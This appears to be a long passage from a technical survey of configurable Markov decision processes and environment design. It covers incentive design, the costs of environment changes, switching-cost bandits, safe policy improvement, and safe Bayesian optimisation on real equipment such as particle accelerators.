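The idea of influencing an agent by changing its decision problem is older than the Conf-MDP. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) leaves the transition model alone and adds incentives to the agent's rewards. A shop doing this would keep its shelves in place and offer a discount in the aisle it wants customers to visit. The agent plans with the reward R(s) + Δ(s), where R(s) is its original reward in state s and Δ(s) is the incentive. Incentives cannot be negative, and their expected total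 must stay within a budget.

Zhang and Parkes prove that finding the best incentives is NP-hard even if the agent's rewards are known. Their proof turns the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items to maximise their total value without exceeding a weight limit, into an incentive problem. The agent decides whether to take each item. Taking an item reduces the agent's reward by the item's weight and gives the other party the item's value. The other party must offset this loss for each item it wants taken, so its budget acts as the weight limit, and the best incentives lead the agent to take exactly the items in the best knapsack.

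If the agent's rewards are unknown, Zhang and Parkes learn them by making offers. Suppose a shop guesses that a customer will make a detour for a 50p discount. It offers the discount, but the customer walks past. The shop rules out every guess that predicted a detour at that price, then tries again with one of those that remain. In simulations on problems with up to 20 states and five actions, this method generally found the best incentives in a few rounds.

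In 2009, Zhang, Chen and Parkes extended the approach to any permitted change in an agent's surroundings and called the general problem environment design. One of their examples is a website that rearranges the modules of its interface so that visitors contribute more. They also put a limit on the number of rounds. If the agent is one of |I| possible types, their method comes within κ of the best achievable value after at most

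⌈log₂⌈(G_u − G_l)/κ⌉⌉ + |I|

rounds, where G_u and G_l are the highest and lowest possible values. With values between 0 and 10, κ = 0.1 and 50 types of customer, that is 7 + 50 = 57 rounds.

Ramponi and colleagues distinguish their work from environment design by saying that environment design assumes a known best response. That holds for only one of the two problems in the 2009 paper. In the other, as in AfOCL, the designer knows how the agent makes decisions but not its preferences. The larger differences are that AfOCL learns from individual random episodes and that its guarantee covers the total loss from poor configurations tried during learning. Both methods assume a myopic agent that does not try to influence later changes to the environment.

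Environment design has continued in automated planning, where *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* presents a method that accepts any objective the interested party may have.

### Optimising through the agent's response

Trying every configuration on a list is impossible if the list is infinite. The Stackelberg problem can instead be written with adjustable parameters ω:

maximise V_c(P_ω, π\*) over ω, where π\* maximises V_o(P_ω, π).

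This is a bilevel problem, because one optimisation contains another. Research on such problems includes work on adaptive model design by Siyu Chen and colleagues (2022) and *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues, 2024). A context here is a circumstance that affects the agent's problem, such as the weather on a shopping day.

Gradient methods have difficulty because the agent's best response can change abruptly. In the grid, the time in the central cell rises smoothly with p until p reaches 2/3, then drops from three steps to one or none. A gradient method that starts at p = 0.9 stays there because the slope is zero. One that starts at 0.5 moves towards 2/3 and may overshoot it.

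One remedy is to assume that the agent usually, but not always, makes the better choice. Suppose the agent goes through the obstacle with probability 1/(1 + e^(2(w−3))), where w = 1/(1−p) is the average wait there, and otherwise follows the edge. It then goes through 98 per cent of the time at p = 0 and half the time at p = 2/3. The configurator's return now changes smoothly with p. It is highest at p = 0.57, where the agent spends an average of 1.85 steps in the central cell, compared with 1.5 at p = 2/3. When the agent makes mistakes, the configurator therefore does better by keeping p well below the agent's limit of 2/3.

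Maran, Olivieri and colleagues (2024), in *Online Markov Decision Processes Configuration with Continuous Decision Space*, also allow infinitely many configurations but assume that the agent's policy is unknown and never changes. Unlike the agent in the Stackelberg problem, this one does not adapt to the configuration. If it learned to walk through the central cell at p = 0, it would keep pushing at p = 1, and the configurator could trap it there. When the configurator's loss for each state and action is fixed, their algorithm has a regret of at most (H + 1)|X|, where |X| counts each state separately at every time step. This is about 900 for a three-by-three grid and ten steps. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. When the losses are random, the regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes T. A general-purpose method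 for continuous choices has a guarantee of T^((1+d)/(2+d)) for d adjustable parameters. With three parameters and 10,000 episodes, the two rates are 100 and about 1,600, ignoring constants.

Other researchers have applied the leader-follower structure to larger problems. In *Social Environment Design* (2024), a leader sets the rules of a game among many followers. This would suit a shop better than the non-cooperative Conf-MDP, which has only one customer, since shoppers get in each other's way. In *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (2023), a regulator's policy determines the MDP in which a firm then makes its business decisions. In *CoNav-UAV* (2026), one drone's dispatches define another's navigation task. The leading drone receives a single reward at the end of the mission, while its follower earns rewards at every step for approaching the target and avoiding collisions.

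### The objection that this is manipulation

In the grid, the configurator's best setting doubles the length of the agent's trip. The configurator's objective gives no weight to V_o, so the agent's interests affect its choice only by determining how much the agent will tolerate. A company that used these methods on its customers would be searching for the most profitable way to exploit that tolerance, and would expose them to worse arrangements during the search.

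Ramponi and colleagues themselves concede that methods which encourage the manipulation of users can do harm, for instance in marketing. They reply that their work is mainly theoretical and, at its present level, could hardly serve a malicious purpose. In a checklist at the end of the paper, they go further and say that they expect no negative impact.

The reply describes AfOCL fairly, since few shops have an exact transition model of their customers for every possible shelf arrangement. But that defence holds only while the method is impractical, and later work has already removed one restriction, the finite list of configurations. In Maran and colleagues' main example, a hotel adjusts its prices to reduce the bookings of a rival whose pricing algorithm is the agent. They also show that their model covers several kinds of adversarial attack on trained agents, such as altering what an agent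 perceives or which action it carries out.

A better defence is that the mathematics doesn't require a harmful aim. A teacher who sets harder exercises than a student would choose is also a configurator whose reward function differs from the student's, and many students would later approve. Zhang and colleagues let the designer's goal include the agent's welfare, and restrict the designer to a set of admissible changes.

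A configurator can build such protection into the objective by requiring that V_o stay above a chosen level. If the agent's trip in the grid may take no more than three steps on average, the best p is 1/2. The configurator then gets two steps in the central cell instead of three, and the agent's trip is one step shorter. Subtracting a penalty for each step of the agent's trip works less well in this example. If the penalty is smaller than the configurator's reward for a step in the central cell, p stays at 2/3, and if it is larger, p drops to 0.

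To enforce a minimum for V_o, the configurator has to know what the agent values. In the grid, it can count steps. In a shop, the length of a visit is easy to measure, but a long visit may mean the customer was lost or enjoying themselves. AfOCL receives only the agent's actions, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. RfOCL could estimate V_o from reward data, but the same data would also help a less scrupulous configurator find the agent's limit sooner.

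## Pricing a change to the environment

The objective J(P, π) includes no penalty for changing the environment. If a new wing would raise the return from 9 to 9.001, the joint optimum includes the wing, however much it costs to fit. Metelli and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that configuring the environment may be "more expensive and dangerous" than updating a policy, and may happen on a different time scale. For example, a driver can try a new line through a bend on every lap, but the team may only be able to rebuild the car between races.

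SPMI and REMPS, the algorithms described in earlier sections, don't account for the cost of changing the environment. REMPS limits how far each update can move from the result of the last one, but it neither limits the total change nor accounts for its cost. This is harmless while the search is only a calculation, but the team has to pay for the changes once it refits the real car.

### How long a change takes to pay for itself

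The team pays for a refit once but collects the return in every race, so it has to know how long it will use the car. For N races, the objective becomes

N · J(P, π) − C(P₀, P)

where C is the cost of going from the present configuration P₀ to P, in the same units as the return. If the cost is in money, somebody has to decide how much money a unit of return is worth.

Suppose a cautious driver earns 6 per race in the low-speed car, and refitting the car with high-speed settings would cost 30. The driver stays cautious for the first five races after the refit, earning 4 per race, then learns to drive aggressively and earns 9 per race. The team loses 2 per race during the first five races, or 10 in all, which with the cost of the refit puts it 40 behind. It then gains 3 per race and recovers the 40 after 14 more races. Over N races, with N at least 5, the net gain is 3N − 55.

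If there is a one-in-five chance that the driver never adapts and keeps earning 4, the expected net gain falls to 2N − 50, and the refit needs 25 races to break even instead of 19.

| Races the car will run | Net gain if the driver is certain to adapt | Expected net gain with a one-in-five chance of never adapting |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | −19 | −26 |
| 19 | +2 | −12 |
| 24 | +17 | −2 |
| 30 | +35 | +10 |

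With 12 races left, the team should keep the low-speed car in either case. With 24 races left, the decision depends on the driver. It also depends on whether the team can go back. If the driver has not adapted after five races and the team can restore the old settings for less than 28, the refit is worth trying over 24 races. (This assumes that the driver earns 6 again immediately.)

If the driver learns the new style in a simulator before the first race, there is no relearning loss, and the team needs only ten races to recover the 30. Discounting makes recovery take longer, and a team that values each race 10 per cent less than the one before would never recover the original 40.

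The penalty and budget methods below evaluate a configuration by the return of its optimal policy, as if the agent adapted immediately. They leave out the return lost while the agent relearns, so anyone using them should add that loss to C.

### A penalty for leaving the present configuration

Silva, Melo and Veloso (2018), in *What If the World Were Different?*, maximise

F(θ) = J(θ) − C(θ)

where θ is the configuration, J(θ) is the return of the best policy in it, and C(θ) is the cost of getting there from the original configuration θ₀. This suits a single planned change whose cost one can estimate. Their J covers one run of the task, so if the change will serve N runs, C should be divided by N.

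The best change depends on the shape of C as much as on its size. In the earlier example of the robot and the door, opening the door fully raises the best return by 1.71. If any opening carries the same fixed charge, the door should be fully open when the charge is below 1.71 and stay shut otherwise. If the cost is instead proportional to the opening, with β the cost of a full one, the door should be fully open for β up to 0.9, partly open for β between 0.9 and about 1.92, and shut above that. Just below 1.92 the best opening is still about 65 per cent, so a small opening is not the best choice at any β.

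Silva and colleagues search with the gradient method described earlier, subtracting the slope of the cost. They restart it from 50 random configurations and keep the original environment unless they find a better one. The restarts matter more when changes have a cost, because in the flat region, where opening the door slightly gains nothing, the slope of the cost can only move the search towards a closed door.

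In the navigation experiments, the charge for each door was about 1 divided by the number of states, or 0.25 in the two-by-two grid. Opening the door in that grid raised the return, averaged over all starting cells, from −1.40 to −0.98, or to −1.23 after the charge. After charges, the return rose from −5.61 to −3.86 in a corridor ten cells long, from −9.56 to −7.24 in a 15-by-15 maze with 14 doors, and from 80.13 to 89.88 in a taxi task with five doors.

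These results show that the method finds better environments, but they hardly test the trade-off. The taxi task has 500 states, so the charge for each door was only about 0.002, too small to restrain the optimiser much. The corridor is more informative. Only the door beside the goal is useful there, so offering more doors should leave the best result at −3.86, yet with five doors the average result was −3.90. Silva and colleagues expect more local maxima as parameters are added. The shape of the charge probably contributes, because it is nearly flat once a door is a twentieth open. A useless door that starts half open therefore produces almost no gradient towards closing it.

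The water-pouring task properly tests the penalty for changing the environment. A robot can pour for a penalty of 1, plus another 9 if it misses, or decline for a penalty of 5. Ignoring discounting, pouring is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than five times in nine. The configuration is the cup's position, and changing it adds a penalty of β times the distance somebody has to move the cup. The researchers estimated the probability of success from six pours by a real robot and tried 12 starting positions.

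| Price of moving the cup, β | Average return, before subtracting the cost of moving |
|---|---|
| Cup not moved | −4.57 |
| 0 | −1 |
| 5 | −2.55 |
| 10 | −3.73 |

At β = 10, the algorithm left the cup where it was in two of the 12 cases. In the other ten, it moved the cup only part of the way to the ideal position, which made the move shorter but spilling more likely.

### A budget of permitted changes

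Sometimes nobody can put a price on a change, but the number of changes is limited. For example, a crew may have time for only two jobs before a race. In *Equi-Reward Utility Maximizing Design in Stochastic Environments*, Keren, Pineda and colleagues (2017) start from a list of separate modifications and look for the best sequence within a budget. Their modifications for a vacuum-cleaning robot include moving a chair and laying a high-friction tile where the robot tends to slip. Order can matter because some modifications depend on others, as when a docking station needs a power outlet to be installed first.

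They compared an exhaustive search with two alternatives. One treats the modifications as the first actions in an ordinary planning problem. The other explores the most promising modifications first, ranked by an optimistic estimate from a simplified environment. Both could use less computation than the exhaustive search, by up to 30 per cent. But the simplified environment can hide the benefit of a change. For example, if it ignores slipping, a high-friction tile looks useless.

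The researchers created ten small problems in each of six domains and allowed one, two or three modifications, such as adding a spare tyre or making a robot less likely to drop a block. The table gives the average reduction in the agent's expected cost and, in brackets, the number of problems solved within 30 minutes.

| Domain | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box World | 28% (8) | 42% (8) | 44% (7) |
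| Blocks World | 21% (6) | 24% (3) | 24% (3) |
| Exploding Blocks World | 42% (10) | 42% (9) | 42% (9) |
| Triangle Tire | 44% (9) | 51% (8) | 54% (6) |
| Elevators | 22% (9) | 24% (7) | 18% (1) |
| Vacuum robot | 15% (8) | 17% (6) | none solved |

The first change brought most of the benefit. The columns are not strictly comparable, because each average covers only the problems solved at that budget. The drop to 18 per cent in Elevators comes from a single problem, since allowing a third change cannot make the best design worse.

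A budget limits the number of changes but doesn't discourage useless ones within that limit, so Keren and colleagues add a penalty of 0.0001 per modification, which is enough to exclude them. An owner who knows what each change costs can solve the problem for larger and larger budgets and stop when the next change gains less than it costs.

Lu and colleagues use a budget for their deteriorating road, but make large changes disproportionately expensive. Changing a transition probability by x costs an amount proportional to e^(α|x|) − 1. At α = 5, one change of 0.4 costs 6.4 units, while two changes of 0.2 cost 3.4 in total. This pricing favours many small repairs, whereas a fixed charge per door favours opening a few doors completely.

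### Costs that recur at every step

Some configurations cost money for as long as they are in use. Srivastava lets the cost of every transition depend on the configuration, so the model can represent a relay position that uses more power for each message. Using the configuration for longer does not lower this cost per step. If the high-speed car also wore out tyres worth 1 per race, the team in the example would be 45 behind after five races and gain only 2 per race afterwards, so it would need 23 further races to break even instead of 14.

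Linearly solvable MDPs, which Todorov introduced in 2007, charge for altering the transition probabilities themselves. Metelli and colleagues cite them as a precedent for REMPS, with a penalty where REMPS has a limit. The controller chooses the next-state probabilities p' directly and pays λ · D(p'‖p) at each step, where p is what would happen without intervention and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that REMPS also uses. The best choice is

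p'(s'|s) ∝ p(s'|s) · exp(V(s')/λ).

When there is no discounting, substituting z(s) = exp(V(s)/λ) turns the equation for the values into a linear one, z(s) = exp(r(s)/λ) · Σ p(s'|s) z(s'), which is much easier to solve.

Suppose a step succeeds half the time, success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and λ = 1. The controller should raise the probability of success to 0.73. The penalty is then 0.11, so the net value rises from 0.50 to 0.62.

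This penalty suits a motor that has to keep pushing a system off its natural course, but it describes a door poorly. If p gives a next state probability zero, the penalty for making that state possible is infinite, so nobody could open a locked door. A real door, once open, also usually stays open without further effort.

### A charge for every switch

A configurator who is still learning which setting is best may have to change the environment many times. The bandit problem is the simplest model of this. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) studies its adversarial form, where an opponent fixes every option's losses in advance and may vary them arbitrarily between 0 and 1. The learner sees only the loss of the option it chose. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best single option.

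When switching carries no penalty, the best achievable regret over T rounds grows as √T. Dekel and colleagues proved that a penalty of 1 per switch raises this to about T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000, before constant factors.

In their proof, the losses of all options drift up and down together, and one option is better by a small gap of about T^(−1/3) over T rounds, or 0.01 when T is a million. A learner that stays with one option cannot tell whether its losses reflect the option or the drift, so it has to switch and compare the losses before and after. Detecting a gap of 0.01 takes on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 switches, each of which adds 1 to the total loss. A learner that never detects the gap loses an extra 0.01 in most of the million rounds, which also adds up to about 10,000.

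A simple strategy achieves roughly this rate by keeping each choice for a block of T^(1/3) rounds, or 100 in this case. Gan (2026) improved on this slightly in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* and settled the exact rate, which is T^(2/3) divided by (log T)^(2/3) for a fixed number of options. Gan's method switches up to four times at random moments within a block and gives most weight to losses close to a switch, where the shared drift affects comparisons least.

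Dekel and colleagues show that regret grows with the cube root of the charge, so a charge eight times as large only doubles the regret.

Whether the result applies to a Conf-MDP depends on whether each configuration's effects stay fixed. In the standard model they do, and each configuration has a fixed expected return when the agent responds optimally. The configurator can therefore test each one for long enough in a single stretch, with few switches. *Near-Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Switching Costs* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) describes the same division in reinforcement learning. With a fixed loss distribution, √T regret is possible with a number of switches that grows only as log log T, but the rate is again about T^(2/3) when losses can change arbitrarily. In that paper, however, the switching cost applies to changing the policy, and the environment stays the same.

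The bandit result does carry over to environments that drift. Dekel and colleagues show that it holds even if every loss is 0 or 1. One can rewrite such a bandit as a configurable environment with a single action, where each configuration leads to a bad state with a probability that varies from round to round. A configurator who sees only the resulting states faces the same T^(2/3) lower bound on regret. This could apply to a shop whose customers' tastes keep changing, although real tastes are unlikely to change in the worst possible way.

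AfOCL, the algorithm that Ramponi and colleagues designed for a configurator with its own goal, assumes that switching configurations is free, but it could also handle a switching cost. If one configuration is strictly best, every switch goes to or from a worse one. The expected number of times AfOCL chooses a worse configuration is bounded, so its expected total switching cost would be bounded too. UCB1 keeps returning to worse configurations, so its total switching cost would keep growing.

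Even a limited cost can be too large. If each of ten refits cost the racing team 40, including the relearning, trying them all would cost 400. At a gain of 3 per race, the team would need 134 races to recover that, so it should rule out most of the ten by calculation before changing the car.

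## Changing the environment when the change is itself risky

A refit that is worthwhile on average may still wreck the car on its first lap. Metelli and colleagues recommended SPMI for critical applications, such as industrial plants where wide exploration could damage the machinery, but they used the word "safe" in its name in a narrow sense.

### What "safe" means in SPMI

SPMI's bound guarantees that

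J(Pₖ₊₁, πₖ₊₁) ≥ J(Pₖ, πₖ)

for every step k, so the expected return never falls. The guarantee assumes that the calculation uses the true transition model of every configuration. If the model is wrong, the real return can fall while the calculated one rises.

The guarantee also covers only the average. Suppose a car earns 6 in every race, and a new setting earns 9 in 95 races out of 100 but makes the car crash and earn nothing in the other five. The average rises to 8.55, so the change counts as safe. It would count as unsafe only if each crash carried a penalty of more than 51. Someone has to choose that penalty, and a large one slows the algorithm down. A penalty of 51 widens the range of values from 9 to 60, which makes a step with the same advantage less than a sixth as long.

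The racetrack experiment had no such penalty. When SPMI could adjust the engine boost, it chose some boost despite the greater risk of a breakdown, because a broken engine counted the same as running out of time. Harm to other people, such as a marshal beside the track, would not have affected the reward.

### What the guarantee can cost

Metelli and colleagues also constructed an example in which the guarantee blocks an improvement. It resembles the earlier problem of getting from A to B and then to C, where the two steps succeed with probabilities 0.9 − 0.8ω and 0.1 + 0.8ω. This time, C brings a punishment of −M. The agent has only one action in each state, so the return depends entirely on the configuration ω. Without discounting, it is

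J(ω) = ½ [ 0.512ω³ + (0.64M − 1.088)ω² − (0.64M + 0.296)ω + 1.981 − 0.09M ].

The terms containing M add up to −M/2 times the product of the two probabilities. For M = 100, the returns are:

| ω | Product of the probabilities | Contribution of the punishment | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | −4.5 | −3.51 |
| 0.25 | 0.21 | −10.5 | −9.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −12.5 | −11.69 |
| 0.75 | 0.21 | −10.5 | −9.82 |
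| 1 | 0.09 | −4.5 | −3.95 |

The best setting is ω = 0. Its return is 0.436 higher than at ω = 1 for any M, because the punishment contributes the same amount at both ends. (The paper's text names ω = 1 as the better end, but its own formula gives the opposite result.)

If SPMI starts at ω = 1, it stays there, because any small move towards ω = 0 lowers the return. The return is lowest at about ω = 0.508, so SPMI moves to the better end, ω = 0, from any start below that point and to ω = 1 from any start above it. For a fixed policy, Metelli and colleagues bound the possible loss from stopping at a local optimum such as ω = 1 by 1/(1−γ) times the largest advantage of any vertex model in any state. In this example, with γ = 0.9, the bound is over 700, which is far too loose to be useful.

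A direct switch from ω = 1 to ω = 0 would avoid the low region and never reduce the return. SPMI misses this switch because it evaluates a change by the initial slope. Since the dynamics are known, a team could calculate the return at both ends and then make the switch if the equipment allows it, for example by exchanging a part in the garage. But a valve that has to turn while a plant is running would pass through every intermediate setting, including the low region.

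If the valve crosses at an even pace over ten episodes, the average return on the way is about −9. The crossing therefore loses about 51 compared with staying at ω = 1, and the plant needs about 117 more episodes to recover the loss. The expected number of punishments during the crossing is about one, compared with 0.45 in ten episodes at either end.

Whether to accept such a loss depends on what harm it does. A loss that occurs only in a calculation harms nobody, so there is little reason to forbid it. REMPS found the best pair in the chain experiment by crossing a region of lower return. On real equipment, a temporary loss is defensible if it is limited and recoverable and the equipment will run long enough afterwards to make up for it. If the punishment represents an injury or a destroyed machine, a later gain of 0.436 per episode does not justify doubling its frequency. A rule against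 any loss makes most sense when the fall in return is itself the harm, as when a power plant must not reduce its output.

### Limits that every step must meet

One remedy is to leave dangerous settings out of the configuration space 𝒫. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes known constraints, which an engineer can check by calculation, from unknown ones, which only an experiment can reveal. A maximum wing angle is a known constraint, so the engineer can reject a setting that exceeds it without building anything.

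If the configuration space consists of mixtures, checking only the vertex models can miss dangerous configurations. In the example above, the punishment is nearly three times as likely halfway between the two vertices as at either one. A configuration may also be safe with one policy and dangerous with another. Excluding every configuration that is dangerous with some policy could exclude the best one, so it may be better to exclude only the dangerous pairs of policy and configuration.

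A constrained MDP, as defined for instance in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022), adds a cost function and a threshold d to an ordinary MDP. A configurator can require every pair put into use on the way to the final one to satisfy

J_C(Pₖ, πₖ) ≤ d,

where J_C is the expected total cost. If a crash costs 1 and ends the race, then J_C without discounting is the probability of a crash. The next table adds invented crash probabilities to the four returns of the driver and car.

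| Driver and car | Return | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, low-speed | 6 | 0.1% |
| Aggressive, low-speed | 3 | 5% |
| Cautious, high-speed | 4 | 0.4% |
| Aggressive, high-speed | 9 | 0.8% |

As before, a rule against any fall in return keeps the team at a return of 6. A crash limit of 1 per cent rules out only the aggressive driver in the low-speed car. The team can therefore refit the car first, keep the driver cautious, and then switch to aggressive driving. The return temporarily falls to 4, but the team never exceeds the crash limit.

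SPMI could enforce such a limit, because its bound holds for any bounded reward, including −1 for a crash. In the earlier example, the penalty for moving the model by a fraction β was 4.05β². If moving toward the target model raises the crash cost by 0.1β to first order, the total rise is at most 0.1β + 4.05β², or about 0.005 at β = 0.025. A policy-model pair with a crash cost of 0.004 would then stay below 0.01.

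A limit on the average still allows crashes. If the chance of a crash is 0.8 per cent per race, the chance of at least one crash in 100 races is 55 per cent. For hazards that no benefit can justify, *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) gives each state a safety value h(s) and counts the state as safe only if h(s) ≤ 0. If h(s) is 5 minus the distance in metres to the nearest marshal, any state within 5 metres of a marshal is unsafe, however rarely the car enters it.

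### Searching for better settings on real equipment

When only an experiment can reveal whether a setting is dangerous, choosing which settings to test is part of the safety problem. Bayesian optimisation is a common way to choose them. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For each untested setting, the model predicts a result μ with a standard deviation σ, which is larger for settings far from those already tested.

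Stenger and colleagues describe three levels of strictness. Constrained optimisation requires only the final setting to respect the limits. A failure budget permits a fixed number of violations on the way. Safe optimisation permits none, so it tries only settings for which

μ + βσ ≤ limit.

This β sets the degree of caution and is unrelated to SPMI's step size. Suppose the brakes must stay below 600°C and β = 2. A wing angle with a predicted temperature of 540°C and a standard deviation of 20°C is allowed, because its upper estimate is 580°C. An angle with a predicted temperature of 550°C and a standard deviation of 35°C is not allowed, because its upper estimate is 620°C. Tests at nearby angles may reduce the uncertainty enough to allow this angle later.

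The search has to start from at least one setting that the team already knows is safe, and it needs an assumption about how suddenly the danger can rise. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) studies a problem in which the user knows a limit, L, on how fast the result can change between settings. If the brakes reach 560°C at one angle, the measurement is within 10°C of the truth, and each degree of change in the wing angle adds at most 15°C, then every angle within 2° is safe. Nobody can derive L from the tests alone, because a sudden rise may lie between two tested angles.

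The theory keeps improving. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves that its method is safe at each iteration, with high probability, if its assumptions hold and the initial settings are safe. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) extends such guarantees to measurements with occasional extreme errors, and tunes the controller of a simulated robot arm.

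Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies that tuned real hardware with Bayesian optimisation. They found that, in practice, studies using safe versions of the method usually set β to 2 or 3 by rule of thumb, which often invalidates the safety proof. With β = 2 and normally distributed errors, about one trial in 44 at the edge of the permitted region would exceed the limit. In one of the reviewed studies, from 2019, Wischnewski and colleagues reported violations caused by wrong settings in the statistical model.

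Most of the reviewed studies tuned a controller, which in a Conf-MDP is part of the policy. The method can search over configurations in the same way, but only if the policy stays fixed or the search accounts for changes in the policy. Brake temperature at a given wing angle depends on how the driver brakes, so wing angles that were safe with the old driving style may be unsafe with a new one. When the driving style changes, the team should discard the old measurements or give them less weight, as Stenger and colleagues describe for equipment that wears out.

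### Results from particle accelerators

Some of the best evidence comes from particle accelerators, because operators must often retune the magnets and a badly aimed beam can damage the machine. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Cyclotron Tuning* (2026) describes a two-week experiment in which a learning agent tuned a working cyclotron at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. The agent trained at low beam current under strict safety constraints and converged stably. A 2025 talk, *Safe extremum seeking for real-time adaptive accelerator control*, presented a different method that tunes magnets while keeping beam losses below a threshold the user sets.

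The most detailed figures come from the same institute. *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022) describes tuning the institute's high-intensity proton accelerator to reduce beam losses while monitoring 224 signals, each of which could shut off the beam. The method first samples settings close to the best one so far, then searches along the line that looks most promising. In the main version, each trial must stay within a tenth of the permitted range from the current best setting. The researchers compared it with versions that lacked some of these restrictions and with two general search methods, Nelder–Mead and CMA-ES, that ignore safety limits.

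| Test | Method | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Low current, 5 magnets | Nelder–Mead | Beam shut off at step 12 |
| | Bayesian optimisation without constraints | Beam shut off at step 19 |
| | CMA-ES | One violation, no shutdown |
| | Safe versions | No shutdowns |
| Full current, 16 magnets | CMA-ES | Beam shut off; run ended after 50 steps |
| | Safe version that changes one magnet at a time | Beam shut off; run ended after 110 steps |
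| | Main safe version | No shutdowns in two runs |

The safe versions gave up little performance. At low current, they ended with about the same losses as CMA-ES, and the main version reached that level fastest. There were only two runs at full current, which is too few to show that shutdowns are rare.

One of the safe versions also caused a shutdown. Kirschner and colleagues attribute this to an earlier set-up, which combined all 224 signals into one and left no safety margin. In the low-current test they modelled the signals separately and kept predictions 10 per cent below each limit. They warn that no method can guarantee safety if the machine behaves in a way that the algorithm's assumptions do not cover. The accelerator had a separate protection system that switched off the beam when the algorithm was wrong. A team that configures other equipment should have one too.

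### Small steps and a way back

Limiting the step size also saved time on the accelerator. Without a limit, the search took about one and a half times as long, because the machine's feedback systems needed longer to settle after a large change. If a new measurement shows that the current setting is less safe than predicted, there may be no permitted setting nearby. Kirschner and colleagues recommend going back to an earlier safe setting and restarting with more cautious assumptions.

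Small steps can also keep the search from reaching a better setting beyond a dangerous region. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a paper on mobile network settings, states that a safe search can reach only points connected to its starting region by safe steps. In the example with the punishment, a limit that allows both ends but forbids the middle would keep the search at the end where it began. Starting from several known safe settings helps. Kirschner and colleagues saw no loss of performance from their step limit, but other machines may have more isolated optima.

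Restoring the previous configuration helps only if the damage can also be undone. A team can reset the wing angle after a bad lap, but that does not repair a car that has hit the wall. The team should therefore run its first trials where a failure would do little damage, as the institute did by tuning at low current.

### Changing the policy and the setting in the right order

A policy can fail in a configuration it was not trained for, so the order in which the policy and the configuration are changed affects safety. In the table of crash probabilities, the starting pair and the final pair both stay within the 1 per cent limit, but an aggressive driver in the low-speed car crashes in 5 per cent of races. This pair occurs if the driver learns the new style in a simulator and starts using it before the mechanics have fitted the new settings.

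The same thing can happen when a team reverses a change. Suppose the high-speed settings perform poorly and the mechanics restore the old ones overnight. If the driver still drives aggressively, the car is more dangerous than it was either before the refit or with the high-speed settings. The team has to restore the old policy together with the old settings, so it should keep a copy of both.

It is safer to train and test the new policy in a simulation of the new setting before that setting is used in the real environment. In the first real races, the driver should still use a style that is safe in both cars, because the real car may differ from the simulated one. Once measurements confirm that the car behaves as expected, the driver can adopt the new style. A policy like Srivastava's, which takes the installed configuration as an input, makes the switch automatic.

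If the agent doesn't know about the configurator, the configurator should first check that the agent's old policy is safe in the new setting.

### Changing the environment as the safety measure

Changing the environment can also reduce a danger, rather than create one as in the cases above. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) considers cases where the danger comes from the agent. In its main example, a robot pushes a box across a room by the quickest route and dirties a rug, because its model of the task doesn't include rugs. The user could prevent this by retraining the robot or by covering the rug.

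Retraining may fail because the robot cannot represent what it should avoid, or because the rug covers the whole floor and no policy can avoid it. The revised system may also have to go out of service for testing. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes another approach, penalising an agent for departing from a baseline state, but the penalty may also discourage harmless side effects.

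In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's model, the robot is the actor and the user is the designer. They share a map of the environment. The actor plans the best route for its own task and sends the designer some sample runs. If the penalty N for side effects exceeds the designer's tolerance δ_D, the designer picks the modification with the highest utility,

U = (N before − N after) − cost of the modification,

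assuming for the moment that the actor's policy stays the same. The actor then plans again in the modified environment. The change is acceptable only if

V\*(original environment) − V(modified environment) ≤ δ_A,

where V is the actor's return on its own task and the slack δ_A is the largest permitted loss. If the actor can no longer do its job within that slack, or the side effects have not decreased, the designer resets the environment and tries something else. This slack is a minimum for the agent's return, like the one suggested earlier for a shop's customers.

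In the experiments, dirtying the rug carries a penalty of 5, removing it carries a penalty of 0.4 per square, and most other changes, such as covering it, carry a penalty of 0.2 per square. For a rug of 15 squares and a single trip, removing it has a penalty of 6 and a utility of −1, while covering it has a penalty of 3 and a utility of 2. Over many trips, either change would be worthwhile because the designer incurs the penalty for it only once.

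A modification is certain not to change the actor's policy if it affects only features the policy ignores. Moving the rug off the robot's path meets this condition, but the robot might cross the rug's new position if it takes another route. Removing or covering the rug protects it whatever route the robot takes.

(The printed algorithm returns the last configuration it accepted for testing, which may not be the best. The accompanying proof assumes that it returns the best one, so an implementation should do that.)

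Saisubramanian and Zilberstein tested the method on a simulated 15-by-15 grid with 24 possible modifications. After seeing at most five sample runs, the designer found a change that prevented the side effects without altering the robot's policy. Considering only three dissimilar modifications worked about as well as considering all of them. They compared this with letting a person approve or reject the robot's actions up to 500 times. That had almost no effect unless the robot also learned to generalise from the answers, because otherwise it often replaced a rejected action with an equally bad one.

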